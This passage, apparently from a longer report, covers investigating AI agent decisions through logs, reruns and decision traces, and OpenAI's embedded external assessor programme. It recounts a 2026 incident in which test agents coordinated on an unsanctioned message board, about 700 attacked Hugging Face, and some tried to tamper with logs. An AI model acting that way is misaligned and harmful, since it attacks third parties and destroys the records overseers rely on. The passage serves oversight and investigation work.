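Finding that the agent never opened the inspection report may be enough for the inquiry. The utility can then require the agent to read the report every time, and ask why nobody had required this before. Copies of the documents matter because people edit and delete the originals, so a link may no longer show what the agent saw. The utility would have to arrange this record-keeping itself, since platforms rarely record the full configuration by default and the EU's logging duties do not apply yet.

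The email is harder to deal with, but investigators can test its effect by experiment. Language models usually include some randomness, so one new run proves little. Suppose investigators run the saved version 100 times with the email and 100 times without it, and the agent recommends postponement 70 times with the email and 30 times without. At most 30 of the 70 postponements would have happened anyway, so the email made the difference in at least 40 of the 70, or 57%. If the original run was typical, the email was more likely than not decisive, which is the usual standard of proof in a civil court. A hundred runs leave a wide margin of error, so investigators would want more, and they would need the vendor to keep the old version available.

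The utility can also record the checks around the model. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a prototype for small language models that makes four decisions about each request: whether to accept it, how to handle it, whether the available documents can support an answer, and whether to release the answer. For each decision, a "Decision Trace" records which check was responsible, the policy it applied, the evidence it consulted and the outcome, even when the check let something through. The final check's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5% when the researchers withheld the evidence from earlier checks.

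A trace like this gives the utility reasons it chose itself and can defend, such as a rule that no recommendation goes out without a current inspection report. Some of the prototype's checks are neural networks, so the trace can show that a filter blocked a request without fully explaining why.

A complete log can still contain a false reason for a decision. Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, counts a decision as reconstructable if the log contains the action, the alternatives and the reason for the choice. About 98% of a simulated warehouse robot's decisions met this standard. That score is meaningful for the robot because its planning software logs the conditions it tested, such as a pedestrian 1.5 metres away. A language model could score 100% with invented reasons, because the measure checks only that a reason is present.

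Storage is another constraint. Temel estimates that full records for 100,000 robots, each making ten decisions a second, would exceed 30 petabytes over six months. The proposal is to keep full records of every decision for a day, then keep them only for flagged decisions and summarize the rest. The bearing decision would have looked routine until the bearing failed four weeks later, so the utility would have only a summary of it. But maintenance decisions are few enough that full records of all of them could be kept.

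### What transcripts showed in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a site for sharing AI models. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the Redwood researchers, they established from the transcripts that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had used an unsanctioned message board, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents had also tried to tamper with logs, so organisations need to keep their records where their agents cannot change them.

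The investigators depended on OpenAI for the records. METR (2026) describes three visits to the company between late July and mid-August. OpenAI provided a fuller set of transcripts on the third visit, after the investigators had noted in a report that their evidence was incomplete. METR says the company's willingness to share more data made the final report much stronger.

Even complete transcripts show mainly what the agents did and when. The Decoder reports that, to find out why, METR wants investigators to be able to run the same models in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A deeper investigation could retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Most of this is possible only with the developer's help. A hospital or bank whose agent misbehaved could hand over its own logs, but could not determine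 what in the training caused the problem.

### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

After the incident, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems. There was some precedent. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), AI companies had given METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and approved which non-public information it could disclose. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named four organisations whose staff would work with it more closely:

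| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that its monitors missed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |
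| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |

Apollo's assessment is the most relevant to chains of thought. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Goodfire specialises in interpretability, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this is useful but looks a lot like contract work.

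Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot that gives Transluce staff six weeks of access, from early December, to raw chains of thought, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and safety case documents. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its report, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version of the report.

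Mowshowitz quotes similar terms for Apollo. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In September, OpenAI had also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

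Critics say this is much less than Altman promised, and Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx argues that outsiders learn from employees what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

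Bank supervisors used to say that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. The assessors are clearly competent, and Transluce's refusal of payment helps with incentives. Influence is the weakest of the three, because Transluce's published terms give it no power to delay a release or require a change. The board committee is closer to Bovens's idea of a forum, since it will see the whole report and can question executives about it. The public will see the edited report and an account of how the restrictions affected it.

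The restriction on internal models could hide the most important findings. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. If Transluce found a similar problem in an unreleased OpenAI model, it could tell the committee but not the hospitals, banks and utilities that might later buy a model trained the same way.
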